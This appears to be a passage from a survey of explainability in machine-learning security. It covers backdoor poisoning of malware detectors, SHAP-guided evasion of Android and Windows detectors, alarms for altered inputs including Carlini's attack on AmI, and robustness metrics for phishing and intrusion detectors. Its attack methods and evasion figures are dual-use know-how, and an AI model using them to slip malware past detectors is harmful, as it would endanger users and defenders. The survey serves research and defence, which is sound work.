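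Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured both concealment and influence. They kept the features chosen with SHAP fixed, varied the values, and compared poisoning random harmless files with poisoning harmless files that resemble malware. The targets were decision trees trained on part of EMBER's second edition or on the 64-bit Windows files of EMBER2024, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Each cell gives the evasion rate without filtering, then the percentage of poisoned files that an isolation forest found.

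| Choice of values | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 77.7 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 | 15.7 / 100 | 99.1 / 100 |
| Combined selection | 46.9 / 0.1 | 86.9 / 0.0 | 7.2 / 1.2 | 72.3 / 2.6 |
| Weak evidence, found together | 28.8 / 3.6 | 79.3 / 1.1 | 11.4 / 2.8 | 98.9 / 10.3 |
| Fixed percentile, no SHAP | 45.6 / 26.3 | 93.7 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 22.8 | 92.7 / 29.1 |

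On the 2024 data, the choice of files mattered more than the choice of values. With random files, no pattern had an evasion rate above 18%, but with malware-like files, patterns of rare values reached 99%. A harmless file that resembles malware has few other features that suggest it is benign, so learning the pattern does more to help the model classify it correctly.

Utomo and colleagues recommend the methods in the last two rows as the best compromises. But on the 2018 data with malware-like files, the older combined selection had more evasion and less detection than the method in the third row. The last row also shows that an attacker can choose effective values without SHAP, though in that case the attacker still used SHAP to choose the features.

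These figures vary between runs and between studies. Each is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation was 14.5 points for rare values and random files on the 2018 data. Combined selection with 17 features and 1% poison evaded EMBER's trees 17% of the time in the original study, 9% in the 2024 study and 47% here. The three studies used different amounts of training data, among other differences. Utomo and colleagues also worked only with feature values and didn't build any programs.

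Other recent work does not use SHAP. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on detectors that read raw bytes, and it needs only the detectors' scores. The attack alters harmless programs so that the detector scores them as more suspicious, then adds the pattern. The attacker can therefore make malware-like harmless files instead of finding them. Xin and colleagues report that this raises evasion considerably, especially when only a small share of the data is poisoned. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) is about poisoning that exploits disagreements between antivirus software and learned detectors.

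### Defences that use the attacker's assumptions

These attacks depend on important features, so the defence that Severi and colleagues proposed in 2024 groups the benign training files using only the 16 most important of these. It treats the largest group as clean, trains a model on that group and the malware, and gradually adds the groups on which the model's loss is lowest. It leaves any groups that remain suspicious out of the final training. The defence needs no trusted clean data and works with any type of model.

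On a tenth of EMBER's labelled files, with 4% of the data poisoned, the defence cut evasion from 98.7% to 7.0% for independent selection and from 49.0% to 1.5% for combined selection. The defended detectors had false-positive rates of 2.0% to 2.4%. Repairing the suspicious files instead of discarding them kept the false-positive rate below 1.9%, but often failed as a defence. With combined selection and 0.5% poison, evasion rose from 3.9% to 19.9% after the repair. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could mix unimportant features into the pattern, which would probably weaken it but might prevent the poisoned files from forming a group.

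Some vendors may not have the training data, for example if they bought a finished model. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) repair such a model by identifying the neurons that the backdoor seems to use and retraining the model to reduce their effect. They report that clean data equal to 1% of the training set was enough to cut evasion from 100% to almost zero, including for Jigsaw Puzzle. The method works only on neural networks, so it wouldn't repair EMBER's decision trees. Experts also have to verify the clean data, which costs far more for software than for photographs.

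### Would a readable model help the attacker or the defender?

The Android experiment in the 2020 study comes closest to testing whether reading a model's weights helps an attacker, because its target was Drebin's linear SVM. But Severi and colleagues didn't use those weights. They computed SHAP values on a substitute made of decision trees and still reached 57% evasion. They didn't compare this with an attack that used the weights, so the advantage of reading them is unknown. An attacker with the weights would also have less reason to poison the training data, because Demontis and colleagues needed few changes to evade Drebin.

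A defender could in principle see the backdoor in a linear model, because the pattern works only if the weights of the features it adds sum to a sufficiently negative number. For example, if a malicious app scores 1.5 above the threshold and the pattern adds 30 features, their average weight needs to be just below −0.05. The defender could look for this shift by comparing the weights before and after an update, but it would be easy to miss among 545,000 weights that also change for reasons unrelated to an attack. None of these studies asked analysts to look for a planted pattern in a readable model.

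The pattern can be harder to find in decision trees and neural networks, because they can respond to the whole combination of features but not to any feature alone. SHAP could still reveal which features pushed a marked file towards benign, unless the attacker had also planted a backdoor that falsifies explanations. But someone would first have to examine the file, which the detector has not flagged.

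Knowing which features matter did help the defender in the 2020 study. The isolation forest found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all of EMBER's features. Limited to the 32 most important features, it found every file poisoned with independent selection but failed against combined selection. Ranking features by importance doesn't require a readable model.

The Android pattern only adds features, so a monotone detector that constrained the right features would give firmer protection against it. That guarantee would hold whatever the training data contained. The poisoned files could still make the detector give less weight to features that malware needs, but it would then miss unmarked malware too, and ordinary testing might reveal the damage.

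## Explanations used by defenders to test detectors and flag attacks

Defenders can compute attributions on their own detectors, without a substitute model. One easy use is the evenness measure from the Android experiments, which helps a team choose what to test. Researchers have also used attributions to design tests, to find cues that exist only in the training data, and to raise an alarm when someone has altered an input. The tests and data checks can reveal weaknesses before a detector is deployed. The evidence that the alarms work is weaker, and one well-known alarm failed against a very simple attack.

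### Choosing which features to test

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Mate! Are You Really Aware?*, built a framework that alters malware and measures how much of it a detector still catches. The tester needs full access to one model and computes SHAP values on it for a whole set of apps. Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the attribution of feature $j$ in app $i$, with positive values counting towards malware, and $\bar\phi_j$ for the feature's average. Each feature then gets a score called its Accrued Malicious Magnitude (AMM):

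$$\mathrm{AMM}_j=\Bigl(\max_i\phi_{ij}-\min_i\phi_{ij}\Bigr)\times\bigl|\{i:\phi_{ij}>\bar\phi_j\}\bigr| .$$

The first factor is the range of the feature's attributions, a rough guide to how far changing the feature could move the score. The second is the number of apps in which the feature looks worse than average, since changing it might disguise those apps. An invented example with four apps shows how the two factors combine.

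| | App 1 | App 2 | App 3 | App 4 | Range | Apps above average | AMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Feature C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Features A and B have the same range, but B is the better one to test because App 4 has a strongly benign value of B that the other three apps lack. Giving them that value might make all three look benign.

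The program takes the feature with the highest AMM, picks the value with the most negative attribution, and keeps the feature-value pair if a tester could make that change in a real app. In the pseudocode, it then keeps only the apps that already have the chosen value and repeats the calculation, so later choices tend to fit earlier ones. The paper's prose describes removing those apps instead. For Android, Sun and colleagues stopped at 75 pairs because a trial run showed little benefit from more.

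For a linear detector like Drebin's, the calculation adds little to what the weights already show. If SHAP treats the features as independent, the AMM of a benign yes-or-no feature is the size of its weight multiplied by the number of apps that lack it. The method is more useful for tree models and neural networks.

### What the tests found

Sun and colleagues tested eight research detectors for Android malware, which paired four types of model with two sets of features. One set came from Drebin and the other from MaMaDroid, which summarises the pattern of calls between an app's functions. They chose how to alter the malicious apps using a LightGBM model, built from boosted decision trees, with features similar to Drebin's. The changes only added features, and any new code sat behind a condition that is never true, as in the transplant attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. The table shows how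 far detection fell, in percentage points, on 3,000 altered malicious apps.

| Features | Average fall | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 74.11 | 50.37 (random forest) | 98.97 (SVM) |
| MaMaDroid | 52.50 | 49.76 (random forest) | 55.35 (SVM) |

The SVM with Drebin features missed every altered app. For one app, adding 16 features was enough to change the SVM's classification, and most of the features chosen using LightGBM had large negative weights in the SVM. The MaMaDroid detectors did better because the changes affected their features only indirectly, but they caught only 36.54% of the altered malware on average.

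The framework also worked on three of four research detectors for Windows malware, where the tester could change only 17 features. Their average detection rate fell to 35.59%. The fourth, a neural network, resisted the changes better.

Sun and colleagues then submitted the Android apps to 60 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. The alterations reduced the average number of engines that flagged an app from 32.04 to 22.65, a drop of about 29%. They report that the altered apps bypassed 37.35 engines on average, or 62.25%, but about 28 engines had already missed the unaltered malware. The drop varied widely among the 50 engines that had caught at least half of the unaltered malware. Detection fell by less than 10% for 10 of them and by more than 50% for 22.

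An earlier version of the study, *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gives a better idea of how much SHAP contributed because it includes a baseline. For the baseline, the researchers used simple counts to choose 75 features that were common in one class and rare in the other.

| Choice of features | Malware caught by LightGBM | Antivirus engines flagging an app, of 60 |
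|---|---|---|
| No changes | 96.87% | 33.69 |
| Simple counts | 76.88% | 27.35 |
| AMM | 14.36% | 23.31 |

SHAP made a large difference for LightGBM, the model that supplied the attributions. Against the antivirus engines, simple counts achieved about three-fifths of the same reduction, and took about 10 seconds where the SHAP values took around six hours. A defender testing their own model therefore has more to gain from SHAP than someone testing a product from outside. (The earlier version also reports an average fall of 91.75% for four detectors, each tested with changes chosen for that detector. The later paper's introduction repeats this figure for all eight, although its own results imply an average of about 63 points.)

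The changes transferred best between models that shared many high-AMM features, such as LightGBM and the SVM. A detector might therefore pass a test that uses ready-made files designed on another model only because it relies on different features, which could be just as easy to change.

### Retraining without the weakest features

Sun and colleagues then retrained the LightGBM detector to repair it. In one version they removed the 220 features that contributed most to its accuracy, as measured by SAGE, a method related to SHAP that scores features over a whole dataset. In the other they removed what they call fragile features, which have a high AMM but contribute little to accuracy.

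| Detector | Unaltered malware caught | Altered malware caught | Changes based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 95% | under 15% | AMM or SAGE |
| Without the most accurate features | 80.56% | 67.3% | AMM |
| Without fragile features | 87.78% | 78.2% | SAGE |

Removing fragile features lowered detection of unaltered malware by 7.34 percentage points and appears to have raised detection of altered malware by more than 60 points. The test is too easy to establish that gain, which would outweigh the loss. The two retrained detectors faced different sets of altered malware, so their results aren't directly comparable. More importantly, nobody chose new alterations to target the retrained detectors. If a tester reran the AMM calculation on the detector without fragile features, it would identify the weakest remaining features, and altering those might lower detection again. Tsingenopoulos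 and colleagues avoided this problem in their antivirus study by training a new attacker against the final model.

Sun and colleagues also give no false-positive rate for the retrained detectors. This is a serious omission because many fragile features are evidence that an app is benign, and a detector that loses them may flag more harmless apps. They do warn that another possible repair, adding the altered malware to the training data, could inflate the detection rate on their own test files and teach the model to treat benign features as malicious.

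### Finding cues that exist only in the dataset

A detector can also rely on a feature unrelated to malice. Arp and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and found it in a fifth of the 30 security papers they reviewed. In their example, most attacks in a network dataset happen to come from one region, so a model trained on it may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of the attacks. The model will then score well on test data from the same collection but miss attacks from elsewhere.

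Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding such cues, which the usual performance figures did not reveal in two of their own case studies. One was the app-store address in the Android experiment described earlier. The other was a set of spurious correlations in the data of a system that searches program code for vulnerabilities.

An explanation lists the features a classifier relied on but doesn't show which of them are artefacts of the dataset. A reader may accept an app-store address as a sign of a harmless app without knowing that the benign apps came from that store and much of the malware didn't. Recognising such an artefact therefore requires knowing how the data was collected. Recognisable feature names also help, but many of EMBER's hashed features don't have them.

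Whether a cue is spurious can also depend on the detector's purpose. A filter meant to block known sources of attacks can reasonably use their addresses, but a detector meant to recognise new attacks shouldn't depend on them. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to define the objective first, then check what the model has learned against it.

The people who build detectors do this work, and Nadeem and colleagues found that only 22.3% of the literature they reviewed supports them. Their survey includes a tutorial in which a designer uses explanations to find and remove spurious features from a network attack detector. It also shows how a designer could draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation, and they recommend considering a model that is interpretable by design. With such a model, a designer can inspect every feature at once. An explanation of a single file covers only the features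 that mattered for that file, so the designer might never open a file that reveals a spurious one.

### Why a better detector can score worse

Suppose a detector relies on the address range in the example above. In the test data, 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless traffic come from that range. After discovering that the detector relies on it, the designer removes the addresses and retrains the model on how connections behave. The new detector catches 80% of attacks wherever they come from, also with a 1% false-positive rate. In the network where the company installs the detector, only 5% of attacks come from the original range. The table gives the detection rate and then the accuracy, assuming equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections.

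| Detector | Original test data | Company's network |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the address range | 90% / 94.5% | 5% / 52.0% |
| Uses behaviour | 80% / 89.5% | 80% / 89.5% |

Removing the cue lowers accuracy on the original test data by five points, but this loss applies only to data with the same artefact. The new detector is far better on the data the company needs it to classify. A designer who compared the two detectors only on the original test data would put the cue back.

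To find out which kind of loss has occurred, the designer needs test data in which the cue doesn't separate the classes. In the Android case, Arp and colleagues used malware from the same store as the benign apps and obtained a lower but more realistic detection rate.

The same question applies to some of the accuracy researchers report losing when they make detectors more robust. In the earlier version of the Android study, network addresses made up 23 of the 75 features with the highest AMM. They are easy to add to an app, and some may reflect where the apps came from more than what the apps do. If so, part of the 7.34-point loss after retraining was accuracy the detector would never have had in use. Sun and colleagues didn't test on apps from another source, so the size of that part is unknown.

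### An alarm based on SHAP values

A defender could leave the detector unchanged and look for inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a second classifier to detect such inputs from SHAP values. They reasoned that an attacker mostly changes features that are predictive but fragile and leaves the more robust ones alone. A photograph of a car altered to get the label "cat" might then have an unusual mix of SHAP values, some typical of cats and some of cars.

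Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer, because these neurons respond to patterns more general than single pixels. One of their image classifiers has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, which gives 640 SHAP values per image. They called this list of values a signature. They collected signatures from normal images and from images altered by various attacks, then trained a small neural network to tell the two apart.

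They tested the alarm only on images, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The area under the ROC curve was 0.966 for CIFAR-10 and 0.967 for MNIST. When they left one attack out of training and tested the alarm on it, the results were almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973. This is encouraging, but they counted one method as several attacks if it was used with different measures of the size of the change. The training data could therefore still include the left-out attack's method, so the result may not extend to a completely new kind of attack.

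Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but that false-positive rate would be a problem for a security product. In the earlier example of a company scanning 1,000,000 files, 1,000 of them malicious, only about one in 54 alarms would be real, even if all the malware had been altered and the method caught 95% of it. Adding the method to a detector like EMBER's would therefore greatly increase the analysts' work.

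Results on images are also weak evidence of how well the signatures would work for malware. An image attack spreads tiny changes over many pixels, while malware authors add whole blocks of harmless code. The alarm would have to distinguish disguised malware from legitimate programs that combine unusual components, and those programs might have odd signatures too. Boosted trees such as EMBER's have no layers of neurons, so a defender would need to use the SHAP values of the input features instead. Fidel and colleagues left data from other fields to future work. One earlier alarm in their review had used Drebin's Android data, but it applied statistical tests to the raw inputs, not to attributions.

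### Carlini's attack on AmI

The more basic objection is that an attacker can take the alarm into account. Attacks Meet Interpretability, or AmI, is an alarm for face recognition presented in 2018. It rests on a similar idea, that a correct decision should depend on features people can recognise, though it does not use SHAP.

AmI first identifies the neurons that respond to eyes, noses and other facial features. It then copies the network, strengthening the effect of these neurons and weakening that of the others. If the original and the copy name the same person, AmI accepts the photograph. If they disagree, it raises an alarm, on the assumption that the original relied on something other than the face. The AmI paper reports that the method caught about 90% or more of several kinds of altered image.

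In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concluded that it is not. He picked a wrong identity at random and altered a photograph until the original network confidently gave that identity, without taking AmI into account. He then checked whether AmI's copy of the network agreed, and if it didn't, he tried again with another identity. He succeeded with every photograph, in a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected none of the final images even though it wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary ones.

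Carlini didn't design the changes to fool the copy, so this wasn't an adaptive attack. He expected an adaptive attack to need far fewer attempts. He also kept the changes very small, with a limit about a third of that used in almost all earlier work.

The 0% figure applies to an attacker who can check each image before using it. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI stopped about 97% of individual attempts. An attacker with a copy of a malware detector, as Skylight had with Cylance's, could make all 25 attempts in private. If the model ran in the cloud, the vendor would receive the 24 failed attempts and might notice them.

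### The dispute over AmI's settings

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, argued that Carlini had been unfair to AmI because he used its default settings. AmI multiplies the output of each neuron linked to a facial feature by

$$2.15-e^{-u/\beta},$$

where $u$ measures how active the neuron is and $\beta$ is a setting with a default of 60. For a neuron with $u=5$, the multiplier is about 1.23 at the default and 1.78 when $\beta$ is 5. Lower values therefore make the copy differ more from the original network.

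Ma and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results when they ran the AmI designers' code with the default $\beta$. They matched the results only by choosing a different $\beta$ for nearly every attack. The table shows the share of altered images that AmI detected.

| Attack | Published | Default ($\beta=60$) | $\beta$ that matched the published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
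| Patch, next target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't tune the alarm this way in practice, because they would have to know which attack was coming.

In a later version, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) generated thousands of images with Carlini's published code. At the default setting, three of them fooled both the network and its copy. With $\beta$ set to 5, AmI detected all three, which Ma and Ye describe as a detection rate of 100%, but their own counts show that this result came with a drawback.

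| Outcome | $\beta=60$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct, no alarm | 4,241 | 437 |
| Network correct, alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Network fooled, alarm | 10 | 1,320 |
| Network fooled, no alarm | 3 | 0 |

At the lower setting, AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the network had classified correctly, or about 92%. A detector that flags nearly every image will also flag most attacks. The correctly classified images came from the attack program and had failed to fool the network, so the rate for ordinary photographs could be different. The two columns also cover different numbers of images, and a much larger share fooled the network in the second, so they aren't a controlled comparison of the two settings.

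Ma and colleagues also objected that Carlini had evaluated AmI only on images that got past it. But a real attacker would use such images, and Carlini did report a false-positive rate. The three images in the later test had been selected to pass AmI at its old setting. Ma and Ye would have had to repeat Carlini's search against the new setting to show that it was secure.

Fidel and colleagues didn't test their SHAP alarm against an attacker who knows about it, and listed this as future work. They noted that such an attack would not be trivial because SHAP values are not differentiable, so an attacker can't follow a gradient through the calculation. However, Carlini's attack on AmI needed only a way to check whether the alarm had gone off, not a gradient through it. An attacker could try the same approach on a SHAP alarm, or train a differentiable substitute for it. Attackers can also falsify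 attributions directly, as a later section describes, which would corrupt the evidence such an alarm depends on.

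## Phishing and network intrusion: measuring robustness and explanation stability together

Most of the studies so far measured either how well a detector resists attack or what its explanations reveal, but not both. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026) scores each detector on its accuracy under attack and, separately, on how its SHAP attributions change as the attack grows. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Khawarey at Quicken, but the detectors were research models trained on public data. The paper gives good evidence that testing with an unsuitable attack can make a weak detector look strong. Its explanation score is less useful because it doesn't measure how much the attributions change.

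### The data, the models and the attacks

The phishing dataset describes 10,000 web pages, half of them fraudulent, with 48 features each. The other three datasets describe network connections. UNSW-NB15 supplied 82,332 records with 43 features each. NF-ToN-IoT covers traffic from internet-connected devices and has only 10 features, including port numbers and counts of bytes and packets. HIKARI-2021 covers encrypted web traffic and has 83 features. Rajhans and Khawarey sampled equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections from NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021. Attacks make up only about 7% of the full HIKARI dataset, so accuracy on the balanced sample is a poor guide to the share of alarms that would be real.

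They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds up many trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. They also trained a small neural network, but only on the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data.

The attacker could change each feature, measured in standard deviations from its mean, by up to $\varepsilon$, which rose in ten steps from 0 to 0.30. The neural network was tested against FGSM and PGD, the gradient-based attacks described earlier. Tree models have no useful gradients, so they were tested against three black-box attacks. ZOO estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time and recording how the model's output changes. Square Attack tries random changes to groups of features and keeps those that push the model towards an error. HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted classes to find the decision boundary and estimate a direction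 across it.

### Averaging accuracy over attack sizes

The Robustness Index (RI) is a detector's accuracy under attack, averaged over all the limits up to the largest:

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The RI is 0.70 whether accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.95 to 0.45 or stays at 0.95 until halfway and then drops at once to 0.45. A defender who expects only small changes would much prefer the second detector. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same maximum size of change.

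The table shows the results for the tree models.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
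| NF-ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021, random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

The last column gives the score for explanations, the Explainability Stability Index (ESI). The neural network has no ESI. On the phishing data, its clean accuracy was 0.857 and its RI under FGSM was 0.610. On UNSW-NB15, the figures were 0.774 and 0.692.

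Square Attack was the strongest attack in every row. Under it, five of the six tree models trained on balanced data had an RI below 0.5. A classifier that labels every input malicious would have an RI of 0.5 on balanced data, because its accuracy stays at 0.5 under any attack.

But an RI also depends on how the detector handles harmless traffic, so it isn't a detection rate. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's accuracy fell almost to zero once the limit passed 0.167. That could only happen if the attack also altered harmless connections to make the detector flag them, which someone trying to evade detection has no reason to do. A score near 0.5 could therefore mean that the detector misses every attack and clears all harmless traffic, or that it catches every attack but blocks all harmless traffic too.

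### Why ZOO overrates XGBoost

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO but very weak against Square Attack. A team choosing between XGBoost and the random forest would therefore pick XGBoost if it tested only with ZOO and the random forest if it used Square Attack.

The difference comes from how ZOO looks for a useful change. For each feature $j$, it estimates the slope of the loss $L$, which measures how wrong the model is, as

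$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(x+h\,e_j)-L(x)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small width and $e_j$ means that only feature $j$ changes. Take a tree that gives a page a malice score of 0.9 if some feature is below 1.0 and 0.2 if it is above. For a page with a value of 0.90, a test with $h=0.01$ compares the scores at 0.90 and 0.91. Both are 0.9, so the estimated slope is zero and ZOO has nothing to follow. Square Attack might try a jump of 0.2, which takes the page past the split and lowers the score to 0.2.

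XGBoost adds up hundreds of such trees, but the sum is still constant between splits. Extra effort made little difference to ZOO on the phishing data. It already made about 980 queries for each page and limit, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey varied the share of features ZOO tested from 12% to 100% and, separately, the number of steps from 20 to 200. XGBoost's RI did not change in either experiment, while the random forest's fell slightly in both.

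They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat output, but they neither reported nor varied the width $h$, so their tests don't quite establish this. In the example, a width of 0.2 would have crossed the split and revealed the drop in the score. A better width might have made ZOO a stronger attack.

The explanation also needs care with random forests, whose output is flat between splits too. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the forest's boundary as smoother because it averages its trees. On the phishing data, its trees could also be twice as deep as XGBoost's, which allows many more splits for ZOO to encounter. Even so, the forest's RI on UNSW-NB15 was 0.806 under ZOO and 0.184 under Square Attack. This gap of 0.622 is slightly larger than XGBoost's largest, so ZOO can badly overstate either model's robustness.

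The XGBoost gap persisted across five random seeds, which changed the training data, the model and the test sample. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each of the four datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

HopSkipJump was also misleading in places, and the number of features can't be the main reason. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that it falls behind Square Attack when there are many features to search, and the two attacks did give similar results on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only 10. But for the random forest, their scores differed by only 0.01 on the phishing data, which has 48 features, and by 0.66 on UNSW-NB15, which has 43.

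### PGD with steps that were too short

Although the neural network has proper gradients, one of the attacks on it was also too weak. PGD refines FGSM over many steps and should do at least as much damage, but it did less on the phishing data, where the RI was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM.

The step size explains this. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, even when the limit was 0.30. FGSM moved every feature by the full limit in a single step.

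Rajhans and Khawarey explain the effect differently. They write that at small limits PGD repeatedly overshoots and is cut back, so it never reaches the limit, while at 0.30 its ten steps add up to the full limit. But cutting back an overshoot leaves a feature at the limit, and ten steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10. They also call the effect specific to tabular data, although the same arithmetic would apply to images.

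Their experiment with other step sizes fits the simpler explanation. On UNSW-NB15, the RI fell from 0.776 with steps of 0.005 to 0.674 with steps of 0.10, below the 0.713 under FGSM in the same test. They recommend setting the step size to the limit divided by the number of steps, which is sound because it lets PGD use the full limit.

### What the Explainability Stability Index measures

Attribution drift is the change in a feature's attribution when the input is perturbed. If $x_\varepsilon$ is the attacked version of input $x$ at limit $\varepsilon$, the average drift over all $d$ features and all test inputs is

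$$\bar D(\varepsilon)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb E\bigl[\,|\phi_i(x_\varepsilon)-\phi_i(x)|\,\bigr].$$

The ESI divides this by its value at the largest limit, averages the result over all limits, and subtracts it from 1:

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

The division removes the size of the drift from the score. If drift is proportional to attack strength, so that $\bar D(\varepsilon)=c\,\varepsilon$, the constant $c$ cancels and the ratio is $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_{\max}$, which averages one half. The ESI is then 0.5 whether the attributions change slightly or drastically. More generally, drift proportional to $\varepsilon^p$ gives an ESI of $p/(p+1)$, which depends only on the shape of the curve.

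Four invented detectors show what this does to a comparison. The scores use the paper's grid of ten limits.

| How drift grows | Drift at the smallest non-zero limit | Drift at the largest limit | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.01 and stays there | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| Steadily, to 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| Steadily, to 1 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Slowly at first, with $\varepsilon^2$, to 1 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.665 |

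The first detector has the worst score, although its attributions move less than those of the last two at every limit. A low ESI means drift reaches most of its final size early. A detector whose attributions never changed would have no ESI, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

XGBoost scored 0.056 on HIKARI-2021, the lowest score possible with ten limits if drift never shrinks as the attack grows. The smallest change tested, 0.033 standard deviations, moved its attributions about as far as any larger change did. Perhaps many feature values lie close to a split, so that a tiny change crosses it and larger changes cross few others.

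The problem is clearest in linear detectors. By the formula given earlier, feature $i$ has the SHAP attribution $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$. FGSM shifts every feature with a non-zero weight by $\varepsilon$, so the attribution changes by $|w_i|\,\varepsilon$ and drift grows linearly with $\varepsilon$. Every linear detector therefore has an ESI of 0.5 under this attack. A detector that depends on one feature gets the same score as one that spreads its weight over hundreds, even if the first is far easier to evade.

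In the paper's neural network for phishing, the features with the steepest gradients were also those whose attributions drifted most. This match is close to what the definitions would produce anyway. By the same calculation, the drift in a linear model is the gradient's size multiplied by $\varepsilon$, and a neural network behaves much like a linear model over small changes. The match therefore gives only limited support to Rajhans and Khawarey's interpretation that explanations are least trustworthy in the directions an attacker would exploit.

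### Ranking models by their explanations

In every row of the main table, XGBoost has a lower ESI than the random forest trained on the same data. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile and recommend the ESI as a "model-selection criterion". Earlier in the paper, however, they warn against using the ESI to compare models, because two models with very different drift can have the same score. They advise reading the ESI as a profile of a single model.

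ZOO hardly changes XGBoost's predictions, so they also recomputed the ESI under Square Attack to check whether the ranking depended on ZOO. The last two columns below come from the five-seed study, where ± marks the standard deviation across runs.

| Data | ESI under ZOO, forest / XGBoost | ESI under Square Attack, forest / XGBoost | Average gap over five seeds | Seeds with the forest ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
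| Phishing | 0.287 / 0.111 | 0.230 / 0.117 | 0.125 ± 0.087 | 4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 / 0.068 | 0.184 / 0.155 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 / 0.159 | about 0.105 for both | 0.025 ± 0.082 | 3 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 / 0.056 | 0.093 / 0.176 | 0.064 ± 0.068 | 4 |

On NF-ToN-IoT, the variation between runs is more than three times the gap, and Rajhans and Khawarey call that comparison inconclusive. Only UNSW-NB15 gives the same order under both attacks and with every seed.

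On HIKARI-2021, the expected order of the models reverses under Square Attack. The paper attributes this to how the ESI is normalised: XGBoost's average drift per feature was about ten times the forest's, but it grew more gradually, so its ESI was better. This explanation is right, but every other ESI in the table is normalised the same way. If the score can rank the models wrongly here, the rows that match the expected order are no more trustworthy.

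The tenfold difference is also doubtful because the two numbers are in different units. SHAP explains the forest's output as a probability and XGBoost's as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. XGBoost's largest average drift was 0.101 per feature, or about 8.4 over 83 features. The forest's was 0.010, or about 0.83 in total. Moving a prediction from 99% malicious to 1% takes a change of 9.2 in log-odds or 0.98 in probability. The total drift was about 91% of that change for XGBoost and 85% for the forest. This conversion is rough, since changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the score, but it removes most of the apparent difference.

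The paper's more general claim is that an attack too weak to change a verdict can still change the explanation. The ZOO results partly support this. XGBoost's verdicts on phishing pages hardly changed, and its attributions must have changed, because the ESI would otherwise be undefined. But a low ESI can't show that the attributions changed enough to matter to an analyst.

### When drift matters to an analyst

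An explanation that changes under attack isn't necessarily wrong. If a phisher shortens a page's address, the attribution for address length should change, because the model's input has changed. Tree SHAP's values are exact, so a change in them reflects a real change in how the model reached its score. A method that kept showing the old attributions would be less faithful.

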